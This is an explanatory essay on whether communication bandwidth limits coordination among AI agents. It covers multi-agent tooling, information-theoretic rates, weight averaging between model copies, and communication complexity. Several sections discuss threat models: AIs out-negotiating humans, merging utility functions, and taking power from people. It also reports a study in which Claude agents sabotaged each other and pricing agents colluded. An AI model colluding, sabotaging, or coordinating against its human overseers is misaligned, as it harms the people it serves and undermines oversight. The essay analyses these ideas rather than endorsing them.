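# Is communication bandwidth the bottleneck for coordination among AI agents?

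## What bandwidth, latency and coordination mean for AI agents

Bandwidth is the number of bits a communication channel can carry per second. Coordination means fitting several agents' actions together so that the joint result is good. Some writers on artificial intelligence predict that machines will act together on a scale no human organisation has managed, because they can exchange information millions or billions of times faster than people can talk.

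The forecast depends on bitrate being the main limit on coordination. If it is, faster links between AI systems will lead to large-scale joint action with little else needed, and anyone who hopes for or fears that outcome should track link speeds. If it isn't, something else limits coordination. The agents may read too slowly, attach different meanings to the same words, or have different goals.

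### How agents communicate today

An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and exchanging messages. Agents mostly communicate in text, which they read and write as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The sender writes its message one token at a time.

OpenAI describes a typical arrangement in its developer documentation. A root agent divides the task, starts subagents, gives each a bounded piece and combines their results. It has six actions for this, including starting an agent, sending a message, assigning more work and waiting for an update. The feature works with GPT-6.2 Astra and several other 2026 models, and by default it runs at most three subagents at once.

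Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends a similar hierarchy as a starting point, but its *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that information can get lost between subagents. If a subagent checking security finds a flaw that affects another subagent's work, the coordinating agent has to recognize that the flaw matters and pass it on. Details often disappear after several such handoffs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, avoids this by letting agents on a team share a task list and message each other directly, but this uses many more tokens. Agents can also leave their findings in a shared folder, database or code repository for others to pick up.

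Whatever the speed of either, a message reaches one agent, while many agents can read the same shared file, in any order and long after its author has finished. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, logged the messages and file operations of Claude Sonnet 4.6 teams across 1,902 runs. In one task, each agent held part of a specification that the team had to piece together. Requiring eight agents to do this through shared files cut the text they generated by about 42%. In another task, each agent owned some steps of a processing chain. Agents were already coordinating through files there, and the same requirement added overhead.

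All of these routes end at the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. A message or file affects an agent only after its tokens have entered that window, and each subagent has its own window. Even if fifty agents have permission to open a million-line repository, its contents may not be in any of their windows.

### Connectivity, latency, bandwidth and reading speed

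"Fast communication" can mean several things. Connectivity is whether two agents can reach each other at all. Bandwidth is how much data a channel can carry in a given time, and latency is how long one message takes to arrive. A lorry full of hard disks has enormous bandwidth but a latency of hours, while a telegraph line has low bandwidth and low latency. The receiver's processing speed is how quickly it can read a message and work out what to do about it, which is a property of the agent, not the channel.

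An AI agent can take far longer to write a message than to send it. Suppose it writes 1,000 tokens (about 4,000 characters, or 32,000 bits) at 100 tokens a second, and the link carries a gigabit (a billion bits) a second. Writing the message takes ten seconds and putting it on the link takes 32 millionths of a second, so a link a thousand times faster would save only about a thirtieth of a millisecond. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of methods for passing data between models, likewise treats the transport of text as negligible beside the computation at either end. The sender must produce its tokens in sequence, while the receiver can process the whole message in parallel, which is quicker but still takes computation.

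A message can also go unread after it arrives. In OpenAI's system, the action for sending a message queues it without starting a new turn for the recipient. The agents that Destefanis and Aste studied had to call a tool to collect their messages. An agent busy with other work doesn't see a message until it checks, and more bandwidth does not make it check sooner.

Connectivity can change while bandwidth stays the same. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested programming teams built from three tiers of GPT-5.6. In the basic version, a worker received text from its lead when it started or resumed a subtask, and reported back when it finished. The researchers then gave every agent a tool for messaging any other running agent. Teams built on the two stronger tiers scored the same as before, within noise, and teams built on the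 weakest lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. With minimal instructions, the strongest teams wrote about 13,700 characters of messages per task, which a gigabit link would carry in about a tenth of a millisecond. Most of the traffic was status reports to a lead that would receive each worker's results anyway. The result may not carry over to larger projects, because the lead could still keep track of the whole project on these tasks and the set-up didn't reward agents for communicating with each other.

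### One goal or several

To coordinate, agents rely on shared context as well as messages. Shared context is the background, plans and meanings they have in common before they communicate. Agents often also need consensus, which means that all working agents settle on the same value or decision. Some joint actions require common knowledge, which is stronger than everyone knowing a fact. Everyone must also know that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

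All of this applies even when the agents have the same goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses "miscoordination" for failures among agents that share a goal and "conflict" for failures among agents whose goals differ. For example, agents that overwrite each other's code while building the same program have miscoordinated, whereas agents bidding for the same scarce computer time are in conflict, even if they understand each other perfectly.

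Agents with different goals may have a motive to mislead each other, and a better channel does not remove it. Their messages may be cheap talk, which is free to send and binds nobody. The receiver then has reason to verify that a message is true, that its sender is who it claims to be, or that a promise was kept. Getting such agents to work together is a problem of cooperation.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of failure from an Anthropic study of Claude agents. Groups with a common task failed to use facts that only one member held, and their accuracy ranged from 17% to about 85% depending on the model. Agents with incompatible goals escalated to sabotage. Pricing agents in the same study colluded, which is an example of successful coordination that people don't want.

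### How many bits

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Five bits are enough to pick out one syllable from 32 equally likely ones, as the French national research centre CNRS explains in *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*. That article summarises *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019), which used recordings of 170 people reading equivalent texts aloud in 17 languages. The researchers multiplied syllables per second by the information per syllable, measured as how uncertain a syllable is when the previous one is known. Basque carries 4.8 bits per syllable and Vietnamese 8.0, but speakers of languages with more information per syllable talk more slowly. The average rate across the languages was about 39 bits per second.

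Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, arrive at a lower figure, about 10 bits per second, for human behaviour in general. Their typist shows how they count. At 120 words a minute, or two a second, with five characters to a word, an advanced typist strikes ten keys a second. English carries only about one bit per character, because the preceding text makes most letters easy to guess. So:

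2 words/s × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits/s

The force of each keystroke doesn't affect the task, so it adds no bits. Similar calculations give about 12 bits per second for a champion inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded, and about 5 for someone pressing the right key when a lamp lights up.

The gap between 39 and 10 bits per second comes partly from how the rates were measured. Zheng and Meister point out that the speech estimate leaves out much of the redundancy in language. The same sentence contains fewer bits when a measurement includes more context. By their own count, someone listening to an English presentation at a comfortable 160 words a minute takes in about 13 bits per second.

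If a language model has a vocabulary of V possible tokens, each token carries at most log₂ V bits, and reaches that maximum only when all tokens are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 100,000, the maximum is 16.6 bits. A model's internal state consists of the numbers it computes while processing text. A state of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 131,072 bits, nearly 7,900 times the maximum for a token. Developers can pass such states from one model to another instead of words, and Liu gives this difference in capacity as one of the reasons for doing so.

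To match the human figures, which are rates, the table converts these amounts by assuming that an agent produces 100 tokens, or 100 internal states, per second.

| Channel | Bits per second | Multiple of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Human behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | about 10 | 0.26 |
| Human speech (Coupé and colleagues) | about 39 | 1 |
| Text, 100 tokens a second | at most 1,660 | 43 |
| Internal states, 100 a second | 13.1 million (raw) | 336,000 |
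| Gigabit link | 1 billion (raw) | 26 million |

The size of the machine advantage depends heavily on which row of the table one picks. Most agents exchange text, which puts them ahead of human speech by a factor of tens. Counting the text the way Zheng and Meister do barely changes this. A four-character token of ordinary English carries about 4 bits, so 100 tokens per second carry about 400 bits per second, compared with 13 for the human listener. The multiples in the millions describe a cable's capacity, regardless of how much data agents send through it.

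### Why raw capacity is not useful information

A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry per second, and the source of a message may produce far less. Zheng and Meister imagine a typist copying a manuscript that consists of one letter repeated endlessly. The typist presses keys as fast as ever, but the keystrokes convey almost no information.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a vector's capacity a model can use in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They left the model unchanged and adjusted a single input vector, a list of numbers fed in where a token would normally go, until the model could reproduce a given text from it. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the vector has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits in total, which is enough in theory for 1,931 tokens. In practice, the longest texts the model could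 reproduce were about 512 tokens long, and the vector supplied about 2,120 bits of information, or 6.5% of its raw size.

That result came under favourable conditions, because the researchers searched separately for the best vector for each text, which takes far more computation than ordinary encoding. The percentage also varies between models and applies to input vectors, whereas agents may exchange states from deeper inside the network. Still, 2,120 bits is over a hundred times the ceiling for one token, so internal states keep an advantage, though a much smaller one.

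A receiver may also leave usable information unused. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) tests for this separately by swapping a message for one generated from a different example and checking whether the receiver's answers change.

A short sentence can also convey rich content because speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation, as Jiang (2026) observes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, an essay on brain–computer interfaces. For example, "Same plan as yesterday" is a handful of tokens, but it may replace pages of instructions for an agent that was there yesterday. A faster channel would not make it useful to an agent started this morning, which doesn't know the plan.

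### A test for the bottleneck

A constraint is the bottleneck if loosening it alone, with everything else fixed, improves the joint result more than loosening any other would. Write J for the quality of the joint result and Gᵢ for the gain from loosening constraint i:

Gᵢ = J(constraint i loosened) − J(as things stand)

The bottleneck is the constraint with the largest G, so bandwidth is the bottleneck only if increasing it helps more than faster reading or a clearer division of work would.

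The answer can differ by task:

- Copy ten terabytes of data to another agent over a saturated link: double the bandwidth, and the transfer takes half the time.
- Decide whether an invoice is rounded at every step or once at the end: the message fits in a sentence, and double the bandwidth changes nothing.

Something close to the second case has happened. Destefanis and Aste split an eight-step invoice calculation among eight Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, one step each. All ten runs failed because of rounding. The agents discussed how to round in every run but never settled it. The rounding rule fell between two agents' steps, and neither agent was responsible for it.

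The test needs a unit for "loosening", because doubling the bandwidth and doubling the number of agents may cost very different sums. Samway and colleagues divide a team's gain in score over a single agent by its extra cost in dollars. On one of their benchmarks, agents must rebuild a program that they can run but whose code they cannot see. Assigning workers to exploration and planning raised the score there by 3.8 points per extra $100, and no other assignment raised it by more than 2.4. On a second benchmark, where the layout of the code is given in advance, workers helped most by writing code.

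The test can also miss cases where two constraints bind together and loosening only one gains nothing. Suppose an agent receives reports exactly as fast as it can read them. It won't benefit from receiving ten times as many reports, or from reading ten times faster, unless both change. An experiment that varies one thing at a time could therefore wrongly rule out bandwidth as a constraint.

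## The argument that fast communication will let AIs act together

Most writers who expect AIs to act together defend only part of the argument. Assembled from several of them, it runs like this:

1. AI systems can send each other far more information per second than people can.
2. They can also read and use what they receive far faster.
3. Each system learns things that would help the others.
4. Faster exchanges let AIs settle terms with each other before people can respond.
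5. The AIs want compatible things, or can make deals that each trusts the others to keep.
6. So AIs will act together on a scale that people can't match.

This runs three claims together, and each depends on a different premise.

| Claim | What has to be true for it to hold |
|---|---|
| Shared learning: what one AI learns, the others soon know | Each AI learns something worth passing on, in a form the others can use |
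| Fast negotiation: AIs come to terms with each other sooner than with people | A deal is there to be found, and lack of time is what prevents it |
| Collective action: many AIs carry out one plan | Their goals are compatible, or their promises are reliable |

Communication speed directly affects how well AIs can share what they learn and how fast they can negotiate. It has much less effect on whether they act together, because it doesn't remove conflicts between their goals.

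### Copies that pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of the shared-learning claim. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects others, and it learns by changing them slightly. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton gave the example of a neuron that used to give 2.4 "votes" for turning another neuron on and now gives 2.5.

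Because the network is digital, its owner can run identical copies on different machines. One copy reads one part of the internet while another reads a different part, and each works out a change to every weight. All the copies then apply the average. If n copies start from weights w, and copy i has worked out the change Δᵢ, they all move to:

w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Each copy has now learned from text it never read. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain. A student has to learn by imitating what the teacher does, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process" in the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*

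Hinton puts the content of a sentence at perhaps 100 bits. In a 2026 interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion weights exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their weights. That is ten billion times as much as a sentence. Hinton's statements of the advantage vary widely. In the June 2025 interview, he described the copies as "billions of times better than us" at sharing information, while the abstract for his University of Bristol *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* that month has "millions of times more efficient". Both figures compare the number of bits sent and don't measure how much the receiving copies learn.

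Bandwidth can be a bottleneck when copies of a model share weight changes. A trillion changes at 16 bits each come to 16 trillion bits. Without compression, sending them would take almost four and a half hours over a gigabit link, but only 1.6 seconds over a fibre carrying 10 terabits a second. Copies that average their changes every few minutes need a connection much closer to the fibre's speed.

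However, only a small fraction of those 16 trillion bits is new information. Suppose one copy reads a million tokens and computes its weight changes from them. Another copy with the same starting weights and training procedure could compute exactly the same changes from the same text, so the changes give it no more information than the text would. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the text holds at most 16.6 million bits, about a millionth of what the first copy sent. Sending the text instead would take a sixtieth of a second on the gigabit link.

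The larger transfer saves the receiver computation. If a thousand copies each read a million tokens and then average, each benefits from a billion tokens after processing a million. This is a large advantage over people, who all have to read the book themselves, but it is mainly in processing.

Averaging is also a poor way to pass on a particular fact. Suppose one of a thousand copies discovers that a supplier has raised its prices. None of the others saw this, so averaging shrinks the resulting weight change to a thousandth of its original size. Larger training steps would offset this but would also magnify everything else in the average. A one-line message would convey the fact better, and the agent teams described earlier did exchange text while they worked.

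### Does each copy learn enough?

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, has replied to Hinton that parallel copies help only if each of them learns enough from each experience. A rough formula shows why. If n copies have k experiences each, and extract e bits of lasting knowledge from every experience, then together they can learn at most

n × k × e

bits. A faster link helps the copies share this total. It doesn't make any copy learn more from what it sees, and if e is close to zero there is little to share.

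Hinton grants that people do better on this measure. In a February 2026 conversation on the StarTalk podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that a human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections but lives for only two or three billion seconds, so it has to learn as much as possible from each experience. He said that a large language model has around a trillion connections and gets thousands of times more experience than a person. Its training procedure, backpropagation, calculates how to change every weight at once and is very good at packing a lot of knowledge into relatively few connections.

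So a defender of the argument can reply to Huszár that having many copies can make up for learning less from each experience. If a copy learns a hundredth as much from an experience as a person would, 10,000 copies having experiences at a person's pace can together learn up to a hundred times as much as the person.

That answer works best when the experiences are plentiful, varied and independent. Ten thousand copies that all read the same newspaper learn little more than one copy does. Copies also can't always work in parallel. If the design of a chemistry experiment depends on the result of the previous one, extra copies have to wait, however good their link is. Experience can also run out. Hinton accepts that returns diminish when it does, but points to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which produced its own training data by playing against itself. He thinks language models could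 do something similar by reasoning from their beliefs and looking for contradictions.

It's less clear that this would work as well as self-play, because the rules of Go determine who won, while a contradiction only shows that something is wrong. The model still has to work out whether to change a premise, the conclusion or its way of reasoning.

### Merging into one mind or one firm

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, takes the argument further in a short online post, *Mindmeld*. *Mindmeld* claims that communication bandwidth and copy fidelity (how exactly an entity can reproduce itself) are the most important influence on whether entities stay separate or join into a superorganism. This is meant to apply to cells, companies, ideologies and empires as well as AIs. Since AIs can send each other weights or internal states directly, they are many orders of magnitude ahead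 of people in both respects, and Gietelink Oldenziel thinks it plausible that they "will tend to mindmeld if left alone".

The post calls the 10 terabits a second of the best optical fibre "probably a wild overestimate" for communication between AIs and gives two tighter limits. One is how much information an AI can process, which it puts at "plausibly more in the megabits range". The other is whether one model can interpret another's internal states, though training might help with that. A megabit a second is a ten-millionth of the fibre's capacity, so if that guess is right, processing is the bottleneck and a faster fibre would not help. AIs would still communicate tens of thousands of times faster than humans do by speech, so the prediction stands, but their advantage would come from how fast they process information rather than from the fibre's capacity.

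The post also treats bandwidth and copy fidelity as a pair, though either can be high without the other. Trading firms exchange orders within microseconds and remain rivals. Two copies of a program that share a goal have a reason to work together even if they can exchange messages only once a week. *Mindmeld* doesn't look at cases where only one of the two is high, so it can't show which matters more.

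Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, gives the most detailed picture of merged AIs at work. In his January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs that can do anything a person can. Patel developed the ideas with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and is only 25% sure that they roughly describe how such firms will operate.

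In the essay's running example, copies of "AI Sundar", an AI version of Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. They review every code change, set the strategy for every product and handle every negotiation. A central "mega-Sundar" sends out specialised copies and later absorbs what they have learned, through written summaries, internal states or direct edits to its weights. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

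This firm has several distinct advantages. Copying gives it skilled labour, because once one excellent engineer exists as software, making another takes only computing power. A whole team that works well together can be copied too. Copying also gives the firm agreement about goals. Patel says that the firm has no principal-agent problem, the economists' term for what happens when people hired to act for someone else pursue their own interests or use poor judgment. Fast communication then lets the centre learn what the copies have seen.

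Patel uses "bandwidth" to mean the capacity to read reports and make decisions, not the speed of a link. The human Pichai lacks the bandwidth to oversee 200,000 employees, whereas AI Sundar's is "capped only by the number of TPUs", Google's AI chips. With more chips, it could read more reports and make more decisions. Patel thinks it could be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar alone. That money would pay for thinking, such as simulating a regulator's response to a takeover or comparing a thousand strategies.

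If the AI copies specialise, they may still miscommunicate. Patel's best case for efficient communication is an AI sending lossless internal states "to an exact copy of you". But the workers in this firm are distilled copies, models trained to reproduce some of a larger model's abilities, and Patel expects them to specialise heavily in skills and tacit knowledge. A data-centre operator and a product strategist trained this way are no longer exact copies. They might still understand each other well, since Patel expects most factual knowledge to take so little storage that every model keeps it. But this shared knowledge is a further assumption, and a fast link doesn't guarantee it.

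Patel also suggests in a footnote that limited communication might be useful. AIs may want to keep exchanging discrete tokens, which need not be words in any human language, because fitting a thought into a few tokens forces the sender to work out what matters. Leaders of human organisations make people keep things simple for the same reason.

The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because arranging every piece of work on the open market is costly. The cheaper it is to organise work inside a firm, the larger the firm should grow. AIs that exchange information easily should therefore form very large firms, but Patel doubts that a single one would take over the whole economy. A firm's internal plans can drift away from reality, and profits and losses are a slow but unbiased check on them. The principal-agent problem also returns at the top, between the AIs running the firm and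 its human shareholders. The AIs would know everything about the firm while the shareholders would know as little as they do now, and better communication among the AIs widens that gap.

### Negotiating faster than people

Another argument, which circulates on internet forums about AI risk, concerns AIs with different goals, whereas Hinton's copies start from the same weights and Patel's share a purpose. Suppose several powerful AIs each want something that people don't, and people try to stay safe by playing them off against each other. According to this argument, the plan would fail because the AIs can negotiate with each other much faster than with people. They would recognize the plan, agree on how to divide the gains and leave people out.

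Supporters of this argument compare humanity to the leader of a poor country that two rival industrial powers want to exploit. The leader tries to use the rivalry, but the powers understand each other better than the leader understands either of them, and each knows what the other has noticed. They eventually strike a bargain that harms the country.

AIs could negotiate much faster than humans. If an offer takes ten seconds to write, like the 1,000-token message in the earlier example, two AIs can write 8,640 offers a day, ignoring thinking time. A human negotiator who replies once a day would send one. The AIs could try out many divisions of the gains and settle on one before the human side knew that talks had begun.

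Most of that advantage comes from thinking and writing quickly, and an ordinary telephone modem could carry the offers. People could also narrow the gap by having AIs negotiate for them, but they would have to trust the AIs to represent them.

The analogy also depends on more than speed. The industrial powers come to terms because they have long dealt with each other and because both gain more from exploiting the country together than from competing over it. Without that shared history, faster messages may only lead to misunderstandings sooner. If the powers had nothing to gain by cooperating, there would be no deal to find, however many offers they exchanged. Even after they reach a deal, each needs a reason to expect the other to keep it.

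### Shared goals without fast links

Several of the most influential arguments for AI coordination don't rest on communication speed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists the advantages of digital minds over biological ones. He includes communication speed among the hardware advantages, but he is referring to the latency of signals inside a single mind. Nerve fibres carry these signals at 120 metres a second at most, while light travels at 300 million metres a second. He lists goal coordination separately, under software. Large human groups waste effort because their members never fully share a purpose, and Bostrom argues that a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal would avoid this.

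Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how such a group might keep its common goal. The paper is about emulations, software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain. Its superorganisms are groups of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An operator would save one emulation's state, test copies of it exhaustively in staged situations, and then put further copies to work. Because experience might gradually change their values, each copy would agree to be deleted after a limited time, and a fresh copy would replace it.

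The result is any number of workers with "stable identical motivations", who can solve collective action problems without a law to force them. A collective action problem arises when everyone would gain if all held back, but each does better by not holding back. In Shulman's example, an improved emulation that copied itself freely would soon drive its own wages down to subsistence, whereas members of a superorganism could all refrain from copying themselves and keep their wages high. They would hardly need to communicate to do this, because each already wants what is best for the group.

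Shulman's superorganisms need members who care about the group, or who regard a surviving copy as a continuation of themselves. Identical values are not quite enough, because an exact copy of a selfish person is selfish on its own behalf and would compete with the original for the same computer. The paper reports a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Today's language-model agents fall well short of Shulman's condition, because an operator can give two copies of one model opposing instructions. In the Anthropic study described earlier, Claude agents with incompatible goals sabotaged each other.

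Shulman also considers two superorganisms that distrust each other and want to enforce an arms treaty. Joint teams, with copies from both sides, would inspect both territories, and every member could raise the alarm independently. Each side would fear that the inspectors might smuggle out military secrets, so cooperation would depend partly on limiting bandwidth. The teams' messages would have to be public and short enough to leave no room for codes. The teams would also regularly return to an earlier saved state, erasing what they had seen.

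Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about these questions for many years, is concerned with AIs whose goals differ from the start. The 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost, for example by merging* argues that AIs could combine their utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome according to how much an agent wants it. Two AIs with functions U_A and U_B could hand their resources to a single successor that maximises

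U = α U_A + (1 − α) U_B

where α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much bargaining power the first AI has. Once they understand each other's functions, the thing left to settle is one number. The hard part is for each AI to be sure that the other will really hand over its resources and that the successor will really maximise U. Reading each other's source code is one proposed way to get that assurance, and it has formal backing in simple games.

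Sceptics doubt that this applies to the AIs people are building. Language models may never have explicit utility functions, in which case they would be hardly better able than people to merge them. Reading another AI's code might be like reading another person's brain scan, since nobody yet understands models well enough to predict their behaviour from their weights. An AI could instead run a copy of its partner in a sealed test environment, but it would face the same difficulties that people have in building one. Similar training doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since humans closely resemble each other and still fight.

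Some people who expect AIs to coordinate well reply that sufficiently intelligent AIs would see that coordination gets them more of what they want, and would find ways around the obstacles. Another reply is that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate a compromise and jointly build a successor to carry it out. Some point to decision theories (accounts of how an agent should choose) under which an agent cooperates with another because both reason in the same way. Others expect one AI to improve so quickly that all the powerful AIs will be close copies of it.

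The appeal to intelligence is the weakest of these, since it assumes that intelligence can overcome the obstacles. The appeal to close copies is more concrete, but it needs a single AI to pull ahead, and even then the copies have to care about the same things. One sceptic considers billions of software copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, running on servers all over the world, and expects most of them to side with the people who created them or work most closely with them. None of the replies depends on the bandwidth between the AIs.

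Coordination among AIs may also matter less to people's safety than both sides of this debate assume. Spanish conquistadors fought each other, sometimes in open battle, while they conquered the Americas. AIs that coordinate badly could still take power from people if each of them is strong enough.

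## When more communication does improve coordination

Some joint tasks require agents to exchange a minimum number of bits, no matter how well their goals align. In 1979, the computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced a way to count those bits. The field that grew out of his work, communication complexity, provides the strongest support for the view that bandwidth can limit coordination.

### The fewest bits a joint task needs

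In Yao's set-up, two agents each hold their own string of n bits and want to answer a question that depends on both strings. Each can compute as much as it likes, and they can agree on a procedure in advance. The communication complexity of the question is the number of bits the agents exchange in the worst case when they use the best procedure.

| Question about two n-bit strings | Bits the agents must exchange |
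|---|---|
| Is the total number of 1s even? | 1 |
| Are the strings identical? | n, or about 40 if the agents accept a tiny chance of error |
| Is there a position where both strings have a 1? | proportional to n, even if they accept some errors |

For parity, one agent tells the other whether its own count is even, and the length of the strings doesn't matter.

Checking that two n-bit strings are identical is harder. A procedure that always used fewer than n bits would allow at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ different conversations, but there are 2ⁿ strings. So for some pair of different strings, s and t, the agents would have the same conversation when both hold s as when both hold t. If one agent holds s and the other holds t, each agent still sends what it would have sent before at every step, so the conversation is the same and the agents wrongly conclude that their strings match.

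Agents can get around this with randomness. If they share a list of random n-bit strings, each can check whether its own string has an odd number of 1s in the positions a random string marks, and they can compare answers. Two different strings give different answers half the time, so 40 checks miss a difference about once in a trillion tries. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger later proved that no shortcut of this kind exists for finding an overlap.

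Two agents looking for an hour when both are free face the overlap problem. If there are 1,000 hours to consider, one agent can send its whole calendar in 1,000 bits, which takes less than a second at text's maximum rate of 1,660 bits per second. Two agents looking for a customer who appears in both of their databases, out of a billion possibilities, may need about a billion bits. Sending that many takes a second over a gigabit link but a week if an agent writes them out in tokens. Bandwidth therefore constrains the second task if the agents communicate only in text, but they can avoid the problem by sending a file.

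### Splitting a long input among agents

Yao's agents have unlimited computing power, but language models don't, so communication can also save them time. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much time it can save for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. In the paper's setup, w agents each receive an equal share of N input items and send each other one token at a time. The paper counts the messages and measures the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, which roughly corresponds to elapsed time.

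| Task | Elapsed time grows with | Messages grow with |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: look up one item | neither N nor w | neither N nor w |
| State tracking: follow a running result | N/w + log w | w |
| Multi-hop reasoning: follow a chain of k facts | k | k |

In recall tasks, each agent searches its own share of the input, and only the one that finds the item replies. Adding agents lets the team handle a longer input with almost no extra messages.

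Parity is a simple case of state tracking. Suppose four agents need the parity of the string 11100100, and they receive 11, 10, 01 and 00. They compute the parities 0, 1, 1 and 0, where 1 means an odd number of 1s. Agent 1 sends its 0 to agent 2, which combines that 0 with its own 1 and gets 1. At the same time, agent 3 sends its 1 to agent 4, which also gets 1. Agent 2 then sends its result to agent 4, which combines the two 1s into 0, so the string has an even number of 1s. The team needed three one-bit messages.

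Splitting the work among agents saves more steps as the input gets longer. A single agent needs about 1,024 steps for a string of 1,024 bits. If 32 agents each process 32 bits and then combine their results in five rounds, they need about 37 steps and 31 messages.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that this kind of speed-up requires the number of messages to grow with the input. If that number stays fixed, a single agent could do the task in a fixed number of steps. If agents only vote on the answer and never communicate, their number would have to grow exponentially with a power of the input's length to solve parity as quickly as the communicating team.

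Multi-hop reasoning needs communication, but in the worst case communication doesn't make it faster. Suppose a manager agent has to find the friend of b's boss. One agent knows that b's boss is a, and another knows that a's friend is c. The manager has to learn who b's boss is before it can ask for a's friend. A chain of 20 facts takes 20 such exchanges. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the team spends a second waiting, which lower latency would shorten but extra bandwidth would not.

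The messages are small in both cases. The 32 agents computing parity exchange 31 bits in total. The theory strongly supports letting agents communicate, often and quickly, but on these tasks it gives little reason to make each message bigger.

The researchers also tried the procedures on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024. On parity, passing results up the tree beat voting, and its lead widened on longer strings. On chains of facts, asking one question at a time generally beat voting, especially on longer chains. Voting sometimes won on the shortest chains, which had four facts. The researchers suggest that each extra round brought another chance of a mistake. Elapsed time rose slightly in the parity teams that communicated most, because the agents kept repeating the question and explaining the procedure before doing their small share of the work.

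### With unlimited bandwidth, a team can become one agent

Another way to measure the value of bandwidth is to consider a team whose messages have no size limit. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a team can reproduce the output of any single agent, because each worker can pass its entire context to the next, which continues from where the previous one stopped. Any difference between a team and the single agent must then come from what the messages leave out.

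Leaving things out can be good or bad. Let M be everything in one worker's context and m the message it passes on. Yu and colleagues write the team's advantage at that handoff as

gain = H(M | m) − β Δ

H(M | m) is the amount of information in the context that the message omits, and Δ is the part of this that the next worker needed. The weight β is larger for more capable models, which are better at finding what they need in a long and cluttered context. If the worker sends everything, both terms are zero, so the gain is too.

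To test this, the researchers compared teams with a single agent that worked through the same subtasks in the same order but kept everything in its context. The table shows how many percentage points higher the teams scored than the single agent.

| Task | What the next worker needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | where an object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
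| Office work (WorkBench) | exact IDs, times and addresses | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Trip planning, strict requirements (TravelPlanner) | details of the whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

Short messages helped the weaker models on household chores by leaving out clutter. On trip planning, the strongest model lost 23 points because the short messages omitted parts of the itinerary that it could have used. This is some of the better evidence that bandwidth limits coordination, since it suggests that more capable models lose more when messages are too short. Deliberately removing needed facts about an object's location and condition from the messages also lowered teams' scores on household chores by 1.5 to 5.2 points.

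These results fit the theory but aren't a very strong test of it. The researchers used each task's structure to judge how much its messages had to contain, and they used a model's general capability as a stand-in for β. Their strongest model was also well behind the best models of 2026.

It's also unclear that these teams needed a wider channel. The links could have carried a worker's full context in a fraction of a second, so the teams' design limited the messages. And if every worker receives everything, there may be little reason to have a team. Working alone and without subtasks, Qwen3.5-27B completed 90.3% of the household chores, compared with 89.5% for the team.

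### Planning becomes easier when messages are free

Communication can also make it easier to plan what a team should do. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) considers agents that share a goal and act over many steps, each seeing only part of the situation. It analyzes how hard it is to decide whether any plan reaches a given level of reward.

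For one agent, this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Known methods take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more agents that see different things, the problem becomes NEXP-complete. No efficient algorithm exists for NEXP-complete problems, and solving them exactly probably takes doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

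The proof uses a game played on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, with a set of tiles and rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Each of two agents sees the position of one random square and names a tile for it. They avoid a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to the same valid pattern. The game is hard without communication because the agents have to agree in advance on a tile for each of the 1,048,576 squares so that all neighbours match. If they can communicate, they tell each other their positions, which takes 20 bits per position, and choose two tiles that fit.

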